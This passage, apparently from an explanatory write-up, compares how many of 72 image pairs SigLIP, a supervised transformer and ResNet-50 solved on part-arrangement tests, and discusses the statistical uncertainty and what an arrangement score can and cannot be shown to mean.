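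With 72 pairs, each percentage in the middle of the range is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. SigLIP solved 56 pairs and the transformer trained on labelled photographs solved 17, a gap far too large to be due to chance. ResNet-50 solved 12, and the gap between it and that transformer could easily be due to chance.

The study therefore supports the idea that SigLIP can use the arrangement of parts, so a non-zero arrangement score is possible. It doesn't show whether a score of +4 for "spout right of handle" is correct for a particular photograph. To check that, someone would have to move the spout in one copy of the photograph, make the control edit in another, and run SigLIP on both.
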